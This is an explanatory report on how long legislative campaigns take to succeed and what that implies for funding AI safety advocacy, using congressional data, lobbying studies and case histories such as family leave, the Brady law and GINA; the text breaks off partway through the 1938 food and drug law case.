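# How long policy campaigns take to win, and what that means for funding AI safety advocacy

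## Campaigns, legislative cycles and advocacy grants

A policy campaign is a sustained, organised effort to get a government to adopt one policy. Charities, professional associations, companies and loose coalitions run them, and foundations and individual donors pay for many of them. Few campaigns succeed at the first attempt, so donors usually have to decide whether to keep funding one before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

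Some of the newest campaigns concern artificial intelligence. AI safety advocates ask governments to require developers of the most capable AI systems to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and give outside evaluators access. Some go further and ask for licensing, or for a halt to development beyond a certain level of capability.

### How a bill moves through Congress, and lapses

Each US Congress lasts two years; the 119th runs from January 2025 to January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a bill's usual path. A member of the House or Senate introduces it, and the chamber refers it to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.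 In the House, majority-party leaders then decide which bills reach a vote. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Most bills in Congress never get past committee. By 2 December 2026, members of the 119th Congress had introduced 17,500 bills, of which 149 had become law, just under 0.9%, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). About 87% had seen no action since their referral to committee. Members had voted down only 71, or 0.41%, so when a campaign's bill fails in Congress, it has usually failed without a vote.

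That is a low rate even for Congress. *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026) counted 121 laws by mid-October. Over the past four decades, only the 118th Congress had enacted fewer by that point. *The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller, 2018), a political science dissertation on repeated bills, took about 5% as the normal rate. The figure for the 119th may still rise a little, since a Congress can pass a batch of bills in its last weeks, as the 113th did.

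The success rate also depends on which measures one counts. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, put it at 2.3% for 2025, or 274 of 11,815 measures. But the 274 included resolutions honouring individuals and one designating a National Bison Day. Only 107 had some substantive effect, which brings the rate back under 1%.

Each Congress is one legislative cycle, and every unfinished bill lapses when it ends. Senator Bingaman's office, in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010), told constituents that even bills that had cleared a committee were dead unless someone reintroduced them. Reintroduction means a new bill, usually with a new number, and supporters must collect cosponsors again. POPVOX, in *What happens to bills after Congress adjourns?*, warns advocates that some sponsors wait many months, or until the second year of the new Congress,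 to reintroduce a bill, and that a bill whose sponsor has left office needs a new one.

### State legislatures and the European Union

Forty-six state legislatures meet every year, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a Texas bill that fails in the 2027 session has to wait until January 2029 unless the governor calls a special session that covers its subject. Session lengths also vary. New Mexico's 2026 session lasted 30 days, while the legislatures of Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania sit all year, as the government-relations firm MultiState notes in its *2027 Legislative Session Dates*.

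The same firm counts 23 states in which a bill can carry over from one year to the next, and 27 that require a new one. (The count is approximate, since the firm's other guide, *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, says that more than half of states allow carryover.) Carryover often comes with a deadline. In California, a bill introduced in the first year of the two-year session must pass its first chamber by 31 January of the second (Micheli 2025, *What About 2-year Bills?*). According to Fukumoto (2023), in *Bills that die one year rarely pass the next*, a column on the Hawaii legislature, legislators offer carryover to disappointed advocates as a consolation, but only a handful of the carried-over bills finally pass.

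States enact a much larger share of their bills than Congress does. Texas legislators filed about 8,000 bills in the 2023 regular session and passed about 1,250, roughly 15%. California legislators introduced about 4,800 bills in the 2023–24 session, and the governor signed about 1,900, or about 40%. These totals include technical corrections as well as contested reforms, so a campaign for a contested reform can't count on the average rate.

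In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all proposals, and under the ordinary procedure both the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree to them. Parliament's unfinished business lapses before each five-yearly election, but its Conference of Presidents can resume it without anyone resubmitting the proposal (Grošek 2024, *Unfinished business from the ninth term*). In October 2019 the Conference resumed 37 ordinary legislative files on which the previous Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and listed another 83 on which it had. It asked the Commission to withdraw 12 proposals. At the end of the next term, in July 2024, 174 ordinary files were still open.

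An EU proposal can therefore stay pending until the institutions adopt it or the Commission withdraws it. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2026* listed 111 pending proposals and 25 for withdrawal. One of those withdrawn was a financial transaction tax proposed in 2013, according to Europe.Table's *Work program 2026* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed dropping more initiatives that had not won enough support in Parliament and Council. Bonini (2026) counted 18 of them in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*. The tax proposal could stay pending for twelve years, whereas supporters of such a tax in the US would have needed a new bill in every Congress. But once the Commission withdraws a proposal, advocates cannot simply ask a friendly member of Parliament to file it again. Researchers have to measure the length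 of an EU campaign from dates, because the number of proposals is a poor guide to it.

### Why the campaign, and not the bill, is the thing to time

González-Aller describes how members of Congress introduced more than twenty bills between 1996 and 2008 to make health insurers cover mental health care, an effort that ended in a landmark law. The success rate per bill was a few percent, while the campaign as a whole won after twelve years. Both figures are accurate, but a funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs the one for the campaign.

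Counting bills can also mislead in other ways. Members often file identical bills in the same Congress, so one proposal can count as several failures. Some bills exist mainly to state a position or draw attention to an issue, and their sponsors do not expect them to pass. A proposal can also become law inside a different bill, which a tally of bill numbers would miss. Senator Murray's office reports that major provisions of another of her bills, on care for survivors of sexual assault, passed as part of a renewal of the Violence Against Women Act (*Murray, Dingell, Moore reintroduce the SAFE for Survivors Act*, 2026).

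For measuring how long reform takes, a campaign includes all the bills that carried one policy, whoever sponsored them and whatever their titles. A win is the adoption of that policy, either in full or, for a partial win, in a weaker form that the campaign has stated. It helps to write down the weaker form beforehand, because after a long campaign almost any enacted clause can look like what the campaigners wanted all along.

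Implementing the policy is a separate step. Agencies may still have to write rules, and courts may have to settle challenges. The policy may also lack money. González-Aller explains that in Congress, one set of committees authorises programmes and another decides how much to spend on them, often less than the authorisers had in mind. A campaign can win a programme that then does nothing because it isn't funded.

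A campaign's starting date is harder to determine than the date of its win. In July 1996, for example, in the 104th Congress, Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard of California first introduced the Battered Women's Employment Protection Act, a proposal to give survivors of domestic violence job protection and access to unemployment benefits. The bill was reintroduced under the same title in the next two Congresses. In 2001 it became the Victims' Economic Security and Safety Act, and from 2003 the Security and Financial Empowerment Act, or SAFE Act, which Roybal-Allard introduced six times up to March 2013. In the 110th Congress (2007–08) she also filed the job-protection and unemployment-insurance parts as separate bills, and passing either one would have been a partial win. In total, the proposal was introduced, in whole or in part, twelve times under five titles in ten Congresses.

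González-Aller, who helped prepare the 2013 version as a congressional fellow, could link bills in the dissertation's data only where both sponsor and title matched. Under that rule, the twelve introductions count as five separate proposals, three of which appear only once. González-Aller acknowledges this limit, which also affects the dissertation's statistical comparison of repeated and new bills. In the Senate, Paul Wellstone sponsored the companion bill until he died in office in 2002, and Patty Murray then took it over, so a count by sponsor would also start again there.

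Nor did the effort stop where the data did. Roybal-Allard and Murray reintroduced the bill in October 2015, as NNEDV's *SAFE Act Will Help Victims of Domestic Violence Stay Safe* (2015) announced on behalf of a national network of domestic violence groups. The 2019 House version ended in committee, according to LegiScan's *SAFE Act of 2019* (2019). Murray returned with new House partners, Debbie Dingell and Gwen Moore, in 2024 and again in 2026. The current House bill, H.R. 8965, went to seven committees, as the official record in GovInfo's *Security And Financial Empowerment for Survivors Act of 2026* (2026) shows. Here is how long the campaign has lasted, depending on where one starts the clock:

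| Starting point | Year | Years to 2026 | Congresses, including the present one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bill, under the original title | 1996 | 30 | 16 |
| First bill under the SAFE title | 2003 | 23 | 12 |
| First bill with the present House sponsors | 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Present bill | 2026 | Under 1 | 1 |

The first row is the fairest answer for this policy. First introduction is generally a practical starting point because it leaves a dated public record, but it omits the earlier drafting and coalition-building, so it makes campaigns look shorter than they were. The proposal has not passed, so the campaign has no end date, and statisticians call such a case censored. Nobody can say whether its full length will be 31 years or 50, or whether the proposal will ever pass.

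### Who can pay for lobbying, and for how long

US tax law treats advocacy money differently depending on who spends it. A public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts, may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. The code does not define substantial. A charity that wants a firm number can elect a spending test under section 501(h), which allows it to spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. For a charity that spends $2 million, the limit comes to

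$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000.

No more than a quarter of that, $62,500, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. The definition of lobbying is fairly narrow, covering only communications that take a position on specific legislation. It excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a committee has requested in writing, and comments on an agency's draft rules, so much of what people call advocacy does not count toward the limit.

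Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, face a stricter rule. Section 4945 puts a 20% excise tax on what a foundation spends on lobbying, including grants that it earmarks for lobbying. A foundation can still give a charity that lobbies general operating support without an earmark, and the charity can then use its own lobbying allowance. It can also fund a specific project, up to the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. If a $500,000 project includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

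Social welfare organisations, under section 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit in pursuit of their purpose, but their donors get no charitable deduction. Some advocacy groups therefore run a charity and a social welfare organisation side by side. Foundations can fund a social welfare organisation's charitable work other than lobbying, provided they monitor the spending. Money for unlimited lobbying has to come largely from individuals and other donors that aren't foundations, so a campaign can have plenty of money for research and still have too few lobbyists.

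One-year grants are common among US foundations, and longer ones usually last two or three years. The average length of advocacy grants is hard to find, partly because private foundations must list each grant's recipient, purpose and amount on Form 990-PF, their annual tax return, but not its start and end dates.

Grants this short fit badly with legislative calendars. A one-year grant that starts in January 2027, together with the 120th Congress, can run out before the sponsor has refiled the bill. A two-year grant from the same date covers one full cycle. If it starts a year later, the bill lapses at the midpoint, and the grantee's final report has to cover a new bill with a new number and perhaps fewer cosponsors. In Texas, a one-year grant that starts in July 2027 would expire before the next regular session begins. Supporting the domestic violence proposal from 1996 to 2026 would have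 taken fifteen consecutive two-year grants, and a funder that judged each one by whether the bill had passed would have marked all fifteen as failures.

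## Estimating the chance of a win in two, four or more years

A funder considering a two-year grant needs to know how likely the campaign is to win within those two years, and how much that chance grows with each renewal. Histories of successful reforms are a poor source for either number because of survivorship bias. Historians and foundations mostly write about campaigns that won, and many failed campaigns leave little record except lapsed bills.

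### Why the winners' average misleads

Suppose that ten campaigns start in the same year and a researcher follows them for five two-year cycles. The figures are invented.

| Campaign | Cycles observed | Status after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | Won |
| B | 1 | Won |
| C | 2 | Won |
| D | 3 | Won |
| E | 5 | Won |
| F | 2 | Gave up |
| G | 3 | Gave up |
| H | 5 | Still trying |
| I | 5 | Still trying |
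| J | 5 | Still trying |

Only three of the ten campaigns had won after four years, and only half had won after ten. The five winners took 2.4 cycles on average, or just under five years. A funder who hears that successful campaigns take about five years may therefore overestimate the chance that a new campaign will win by then.

Campaigns H, I and J are censored, meaning they had not finished when the study ended. Leaving them out biases the average downward, because they are the slowest of the ten. If the researcher later found that H had won in its eighth cycle and I in its eleventh, the winners' average would rise to 4.4 cycles, or nearly nine years.

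A better measure is the win rate per cycle, which statisticians call the hazard. It is the share of campaigns still trying at the start of a cycle that win during that cycle. Here, two of ten won in the first cycle, one of the remaining eight won in the second, and, after F gave up, one of the remaining six won in the third. Together, the campaigns spent 32 cycles trying and won five times, a rate of about 16% per cycle. If that rate held, a campaign would take 6.4 cycles on average to win, or almost 13 years.

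The rate also gives the chance of winning over several cycles. If a campaign has a chance *h* of winning in each cycle, its chance of winning within *n* cycles is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At 16%, that comes to about 29% over two cycles and 58% over five.

The calculation drops campaigns F and G from the point when they gave up, which assumes they would otherwise have done as well as the campaigns that carried on. Campaigns often stop because their prospects are bad, so the estimated chance of a win is probably too high. A funder who wants to know how often grants end in a law should count F and G as failures.

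### Ninety-eight lobbying issues over four years

To measure a win rate properly, a researcher has to choose the campaigns before knowing how they end. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues did this for lobbying of the US federal government in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked 98 issues at random and followed each one through two Congresses, about four years.

There is no list of every issue lobbyists work on, so the researchers built their sample in stages. US law requires organisations that lobby to file reports, and the team drew organisations from those reports, giving the most active ones the highest chance of selection. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, which gave each of the organisation's issues an equal chance of coming up. The answers ranged from permanent normal trade relations with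 China to pay for clinical social workers who treat Medicaid patients in nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002 the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about these issues.

The sample therefore reflects what lobbyists were working on, and many of the issues were minor. It probably undercounts lawsuits and narrow regulatory disputes, since government-relations staff deal mainly with Congress. But it is much more useful to a funder than a collection of famous reforms, because an issue could enter the sample even if no one in Congress had paid attention to it.

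The researchers sorted outcomes into no change, modest change and significant change. Significant changes were likely to have a large impact, and advocates usually got most or all of what they had asked for. When the change was modest, they typically got only part of it. For example, health professionals wanted standard insurance to cover hearing tests for infants, and after years of work they got 22 federal grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each.

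After the first two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. It had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 17. After four years the numbers were 58, 13 and 27. All ten of the additional changes were significant ones, on issues where nothing had happened in the first cycle. The win rates depend on whether one counts the modest changes:

| What counts as a change | First cycle | Second cycle | Within four years |
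| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest or significant | 30 of 98 (31%) | 10 of 68 (15%) | 40 of 98 (41%) |
| Significant only | 17 of 98 (17%) | 10 of 81 (12%) | 27 of 98 (28%) |

The rate of any change fell by half from the first cycle to the second, while the rate of significant change fell by less than a third. The first rate fell further because all the modest changes came in the first two years. None of the 13 issues with modest changes saw a significant change in the next two years. This is a small number of cases over a short time, but it doesn't support the idea that a partial win soon leads to a full one.

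The samples are small, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of any change is about 22% to 40% in the first cycle and 8% to 25% in the second.

The rate could have fallen without any campaign's prospects getting worse, if the easier issues were settled first and the harder ones remained. Suppose that one issue in five was bound to change in the first cycle, and that every other issue had a steady 14% chance in each cycle. The rate would then be 31% in the first cycle and 14% in the second, very close to the real figures. The sample did contain some issues on which Congress was likely to act on schedule, such as the farm bill it passed in 2002. For a funder the consequence is much the same either way, because a campaign that has just failed is more likely to be one of the hard ones, and so less likely to win in the next cycle. González-Aller found a similar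 pattern in House bills from 1979 to 2015, where reintroduced bills were less likely to succeed.

Most of the 98 issues were also old when the study began. On 62 of them, lobbying started before the first two-year window and continued after it, so these efforts lasted at least six years. Another 25 began during the window and continued after it, 5 began before it and ended during it, and only 6 began and ended within it. A sample taken at one moment tends to catch long efforts, because an issue that lobbyists work on for ten years has many more chances to turn up than one they drop after a few months. The 31% is therefore the rate for a mixture of new and old efforts in the first cycle observed, and a new campaign's chance of winning in its first Congress could be higher or lower.

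### What raised or lowered the chance

The position of the president's administration made the largest difference. Baumgartner and colleagues grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a side, and scored each side on how much of its goal it achieved. With other factors held at their median values, a side that wanted change had an expected chance of .24 of at least partial success within two years if the administration was not defending the existing policy, and .06 if it was.

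Of the 18 issues of the latter kind, one saw significant change within two years and three within four. One of those three was the nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, where a new president reversed his predecessor's position. By the fourth year, the estimated effect of the administration's opposition was about half as large, and the evidence for it was weaker. A campaign that faces a hostile administration may therefore do better to plan for the next administration than to spend heavily on the present Congress.

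Support from the administration helped just as much. A side defending existing policy had an expected .88 chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a .29 chance if it was. The administration pushed for change on 12 issues, and policy changed significantly on seven of them within two years. These figures may exaggerate the president's influence, since presidents can choose fights they expect to win.

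Money mattered less than most people would expect. The researchers combined ten measures of a side's resources, including its lobbyists, lobbying budget, campaign contributions and membership, into an index. Its correlation with success was .08, too weak to distinguish from chance. Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

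The main reason is that well-funded sides tend to attract well-funded opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in funding. Policy changed on five of the twelve issues where the side seeking change had the advantage, and on one of the seven where the defenders of existing policy had it.

A side's resources relative to its opponents' were a better predictor than its resources alone. For a side that wanted change, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile on that measure raised the expected chance of success within two years from .17 to .32. By the fourth year the relationship had disappeared. Perhaps money speeds up some changes that would have happened anyway, but 107 sides are too few to establish that. For defenders of existing policy, the same increase raised the expected chance of keeping it for two years from .76 to .94, and some of the advantage remained after four years.

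An increase from .17 to .32 would still be worth a lot to a funder if the policy were valuable enough. But the comparison can't show how much difference one more grant would make, because it covers all the resources each side had, and the sides differed in resources for many reasons.

Little else helped to predict the outcome. Policy changed about as often on partisan issues as on nonpartisan ones, and media and government attention were only weakly related to change. The number of allies on a side did not reliably predict success either. A funder can use the model for sides seeking change to adjust an estimate to account for the administration's position, but the model explained only a small part of the variation in outcomes after two years, and even less after four.

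### When a policy change is not a win

The 31% and 15% measure how often policy changed, not how often campaigners won. On 22 of the issues, several sides wanted change but worked against one another, so a win for one could be a defeat for another.

Some changes also undid what earlier campaigners had won. In 1997 the Interior Department's solicitor issued an opinion that limited how much public land a mine could use for processing ore and other support work. Environmental groups welcomed it. The mining industry went to Congress, but by the end of 1999 it had obtained only an exemption for one proposed mine in Washington State. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, the Interior Department rescinded the policy, so the industry won after four years and the environmental groups lost a policy they already had.

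This was one of several reversals after the change of president. Marie Hojnacki, Jeffrey Berry, Beth Leech and Kathleen Marchetti discussed the 98 issues in an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They note that the Bush administration also overturned Clinton-era ergonomic standards meant to reduce injuries at work. Some of the ten changes in the second cycle may therefore have been defeats for people who had campaigned in the 1990s. A funder of challengers should treat the rates of policy change as overestimates of the chance of a win. The model's .24 is a better starting point for a two-year estimate because it measures success for a particular side.

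Campaigners can also win without legislation. Citizen groups supported a provision to let manufacturers produce generic versions of patented AIDS drugs for Africa, and drug companies with far more money opposed it. Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. Anyone tracking only legislation would have recorded the campaign as a failure.

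The same article reports that citizen groups and business groups got what they wanted equally often when they faced opposition. When nobody opposed them, business groups often succeeded, while policymakers mostly ignored citizen groups. Its example is groups seeking changes to criminal justice, which had no organised opponents but also too little support to move policy. A citizen campaign may therefore lack opponents only because nobody has noticed it.

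### Policy proposals and state campaigns

Researchers can also sample proposals in Congress instead of the work of lobbyists. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* (Burstein, Froese and Bauldry, 2005) took a stratified random sample of 60 policy proposals from the 101st Congress (1989–90) and traced each from its introduction until it became law or disappeared. It counted identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal, even when they were introduced in different Congresses.

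Most of the proposals were on the agenda for only a short time, while most efforts in the lobbying study lasted at least six years. These findings are compatible because the samples differ. The lobbying study included an issue only if an organisation was paying someone to work on it. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, however, and many bills never have an organised campaign behind them. In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, a later book on the same 60 proposals, Burstein found very little political activity of any kind on most issues.

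Brief attention also isn't evidence of quick success, since a proposal can leave the agenda without being enacted. Burstein and colleagues linked bills by near-identical wording, so a policy that returned in a substantially different text would be counted as a new proposal. Their finding is therefore a better guide to how long a particular text survives than to how long a campaign lasts. It does suggest that a funder shouldn't take a newly introduced bill as a sign of a sustained effort.

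Neither sample consists of grant-funded campaigns. The closest thing to that is the record of 50CAN, a US network of state and local education advocacy groups. Porter Magee (2020), in *Goals, Strategies, Tactics, People and Money*, reported on all 274 of the network's campaigns in 17 states from 2011 to 2019. They won 134 times, or 49%. The rate depended heavily on the size of the goal:

| Size of goal | Example | Win rate |
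| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Free advanced placement exams for low-income students | 56% |
| Medium | More money for school buildings | 49% |
| Large | Comprehensive reform of the school funding system | 22% |

A funder of a large, contested reform should start from the 22%, though even that may be too high because 50CAN grades its own campaigns. Its national staff score each one at the end of the year as a win, a loss or progress made, and Porter Magee is its founder and chief executive. As a safeguard, each local team has to submit a plan beforehand that states the specific result that would count as a win. But the teams choose their own goals, and a team under pressure to show annual wins has a reason to choose goals it can reach.

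Porter Magee reports that 50CAN's campaigns took an average of 1.6 years from start to victory, and contrasts this with the common belief that policy change can take decades. The average covers only campaigns that won, so it leaves out the 140 without a win, including any that were still making progress. Because the record covers only nine years, it could not include a win that took ten, and a campaign that began in 2019 could count only if it won within the year. A funder therefore can't use the figure as the expected length of a new campaign.

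Results also varied widely between places. The Florida and Virginia groups had no wins, while those in New Jersey, South Carolina and Tennessee won at least 70% of the time. Groups with annual budgets above $750,000 won 56% of their campaigns, compared with 33% for those with budgets below $350,000. Money seems to have had a stronger effect here than in the federal study. But Porter Magee does not adjust for the difficulty of the goals or the strength of the opposition, and donors may have given more to groups that were already doing well.

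### Beyond four years

The federal study followed its issues for four years, so the 58 without any change are censored. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that over a longer period the success rate might have topped 50%. Whether it would have depends on what happens to the win rate in later cycles. Here is the share of the 98 issues that would have changed under two different assumptions:

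| Years since the study began | If the rate stays at 15% per cycle | If the rate halves in each later cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (observed) | 41% | 41% |
| 6 | 50% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 47% |
| 10 | 63% | 48% |

If the rate stays steady, the share passes one half soon after the sixth year and keeps growing, but if the rate halves each time, the share levels off at about 49%. Two cycles of data are consistent with both assumptions. Baumgartner and colleagues leaned towards the more pessimistic one. They thought that many of the challenges would fail, since many of the issues were on the edge of the agenda and showed no sign of moving closer to the centre.

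A long run of failures is not enough to tell whether a single campaign was unlucky or had almost no chance. The domestic violence proposal that Representative Roybal-Allard first introduced in 1996 has since gone through fourteen full Congresses without passing. Even with a steady 15% chance per cycle, about one campaign in ten would fail fourteen times in a row through bad luck alone. A proposal with almost no chance would probably have the same record.

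A longer follow-up could narrow this down, and the original team has begun one. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues went back to the same 98 issues to see whether the original winners were still the winners and whether business groups had gained on citizen groups. Baumgartner's *Conference Papers and Works in Progress* lists it as a presentation at a political science conference in Prague in September 2023. The abstract includes these questions but no results, and the team does not appear to have published any since.

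In the meantime, a funder has to work with a range. For a federal campaign that has gone four years without a win, the two assumptions give a roughly 7% to 15% chance that the policy will change in the next two years. The chance of a win is somewhat lower, because some changes will go against the campaign. If the administration is defending the existing policy, the funder should start at or below the bottom of the range and revise the estimate when the administration changes.

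## How many cycles individual reforms took

Successful campaigns vary widely in length. The ten below produced seven acts of Congress, a British law, an international treaty and a US Supreme Court ruling. The length of each campaign for a law is the time from the first bill to signature. The treaty is measured from the launch of the campaign to signature, and the ruling from the first court decision to the Supreme Court's judgment. All lengths are in rounded years.

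| Reform | Start | Failures on the way | Adoption | Years | Congresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take It Down Act (intimate images posted without consent) | June 2024 | House took no vote before the Congress ended | May 2025 | 1 | 2 |
| UK Climate Change Act | April 2005 | Backbench bill lapsed | November 2008 | 4 | – |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | June 1933 | One lapse, one defeat in the House | June 1938 | 5 | 3 |
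| Landmine ban treaty | October 1992 | UN conference ended without a ban | December 1997 | 5 | – |
| McCain–Feingold campaign finance law | September 1995 | Senate filibusters in three Congresses | March 2002 | 7 | 4 |
| Brady handgun law | February 1987 | House defeat, lapse, Senate filibuster | November 1993 | 7 | 4 |
| Family and Medical Leave Act | April 1985 | Two lapses, two vetoes | February 1993 | 8 | 5 |
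| Chemical safety reform | July 2005 | Lapses in five Congresses | June 2016 | 11 | 6 |
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | December 1995 | Lapses in six Congresses | May 2008 | 12 | 7 |
| Same-sex marriage nationwide | May 1993 | At least 23 major setbacks | June 2015 | 22 | – |

The median reform took seven years, and the median act of Congress took four Congresses. The number of Congresses doesn't convert neatly into years. The Take It Down Act took two Congresses but only eleven months, because its sponsors first introduced it half a year before a Congress ended.

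### Family leave: two vetoes and a new president

Supporters of family leave wanted to let workers take time off for a new child or a sick relative without losing their jobs. Early bills offered up to 26 weeks of leave, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Guarantees Job Security During Family Emergencies*, and conservatives in both parties thought this would heavily burden businesses. The first two Congresses to consider family leave did not pass a bill.

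In February 1989 Representative William Clay introduced a version of the family leave bill that eventually had 151 cosponsors. By the time it reached President George H. W. Bush in 1990, it covered only employers with at least 50 workers. Bush vetoed it anyway. In his veto message, published by The American Presidency Project, he praised family leave as a benefit but objected to the federal government requiring it. The House then voted 232 to 195 in favor of overriding the veto, according to the Library of Congress' *Bill Summary & Status*. That was 53 votes short of the 285 needed for a two-thirds majority.

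Congress passed another version in 1992, and Bush (1992) vetoed it for much the same reasons. This time the Senate voted to override, but the House fell 27 votes short. According to a later Time profile, Edward Kennedy told colleagues during the Senate debate that Bill Clinton would sign the bill as president. Clinton won the election about five weeks after the House vote.

The new president signed the Family and Medical Leave Act on 5 February 1993, sixteen days after taking office. Senate Republicans had nearly blocked the bill with an unrelated amendment on gay people in the military, and their leader, Bob Dole, still objected to it, as he had through eight years of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Family Feud* (1996). The final House vote was 247 to 152 (Los Angeles Times, 1993), still short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so another veto would probably have stopped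 the bill again.

The bill's text had changed substantially since the 1980s, but the 50-worker threshold was the same in 1990, 1992 and 1993. Earlier concessions helped supporters get a bill through Congress, and the change of president then allowed it to become law. In October 1992, a funder would have seen a campaign that had failed in four successive Congresses, although it was four months from winning.

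### Four bills that got stuck inside Congress

Clinton also signed the Brady law, which required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers. It is named after James Brady, the White House press secretary who was disabled in the 1981 attempt to kill President Reagan. Bea and Sayler (1997) list each vote in *Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*. In 1988 the House voted 228 to 182 to replace the first bill's waiting period with a study of other ways to identify felons. A second bill cleared committee in 1990 but never reached the floor. In 1991 the House passed a third, and both chambers then put handgun provisions into a larger crime bill, which stalled in the Senate when supporters could not end debate.

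In 1993 the sponsors again introduced the handgun bill separately. On 19 November a Senate vote to end debate failed, with 57 in favour and 42 against, but the next day the Senate passed the bill by 63 to 36. The compromise text, much of which came from the failed crime bill, imposed a waiting period for five years and then replaced it with a computerised instant check, the alternative that many opponents of waiting periods preferred. Since the last failure, supporters had gained a sympathetic president and separated their proposal from the crime bill.

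The genetic non-discrimination law had far broader support but took longer. It prohibits health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*, the Senate passed the bill by 95 to 0 in 2003 and by 98 to 0 in the next Congress. The bill lapsed in the House both times.

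Slaughter (2013), the bill's first House sponsor, writes in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* that Republican committee chairs would not move the bill and that a coalition of employers led by the US Chamber of Commerce encouraged them to block it. In 1998 she tried a discharge petition, which brings a bill out of committee if 218 members, a majority of the House, sign it. The bill had more than 200 cosponsors, but Republicans would have had to defy their own leaders to sign, and the petition failed. By 2003–04 the bill had 242 cosponsors, more than enough to pass it. The chairs still didn't act in the next Congress, even though a Republican, Judy Biggert, took over as lead sponsor and President George W. Bush's administration supported the bill.

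Democrats won control of the House in the 2006 elections, and in April 2007 the House passed the bill by 420 to 3. The lopsided vote supports Slaughter's claim that the chairs had been the main obstacle, though she is a Democrat and had reason to blame the other party. In earlier Congresses, the sponsors had already made their largest concessions, such as leaving out life, disability and long-term care insurance. Senator Tom Coburn still held the bill up for a year to get further changes. Slaughter suspects that many senators had voted for it in 2003 and 2005 because they knew the House would stop it. If so, the unanimous Senate votes overstated the bill's support.

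The Senate was at first the main obstacle to McCain–Feingold, which banned unlimited "soft money" donations to the national parties. The House passed versions in 1998 and 1999, and opponents filibustered both in the Senate. The Senate passed the bill in 2001, but by then House leaders were resisting it. Supporters completed a discharge petition to force a House vote in January 2002, shortly after the collapse of the energy company Enron had drawn attention to corporate political donations.

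Chemical safety reform took eleven years and passed after its sponsors compromised. In 2005 Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have made manufacturers show that their chemicals were safe. Versions of it failed in successive Congresses. In 2013 Lautenberg agreed on a weaker bill with the Republican David Vitter. He died a few weeks later, and Tom Udall took over for the Democrats. The 2016 law gave federal regulators more power to test and restrict chemicals, but it also limited what states could do, as the industry wanted. A funder who had supported the 2005 bill would have had to decide whether to count this as a full or partial win.

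### The 1938 food and drug law, and a poisoned medicine

A 1906 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act against false labels but not false advertising, and gave it no general authority over cosmetics. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Roosevelt's approval for a replacement law. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, traced it through three Congresses in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* and admitted he was a biased judge of the result.

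The drafters asked trade groups for their opinions but showed them no text, and Cavers later thought that publishing a draft first would have avoided much of the hostility. Medicine makers attacked the bill as a threat to people's right to treat themselves, and publishers worried about losing advertising. Senator Royal Copeland, the sponsor, introduced two revised versions in early 1934. The Senate discussed the second for an hour that May and went no further.

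In the next Congress the Senate passed a weaker bill, after voting 44 to 29 to limit the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in several places at once. The House passed its own version in June 1936. It gave control of advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which already policed it and had lobbied hard to keep the job. Copeland proposed a compromise under which the FDA would control only advertising that affected health. The House rejected it 190 to 70 on 20 June. One opponent had presented the vote as a choice between Tugwell, whom the affected industries hated, and a former House colleague who sat on the Commission.

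The Senate passed another version in March 1937. The House had yet to act on it when a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. Cavers estimated that the product killed between 73 and just over 90 people, while Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, gives 107 deaths, many of them children. The FDA could legally seize the product only because the company called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

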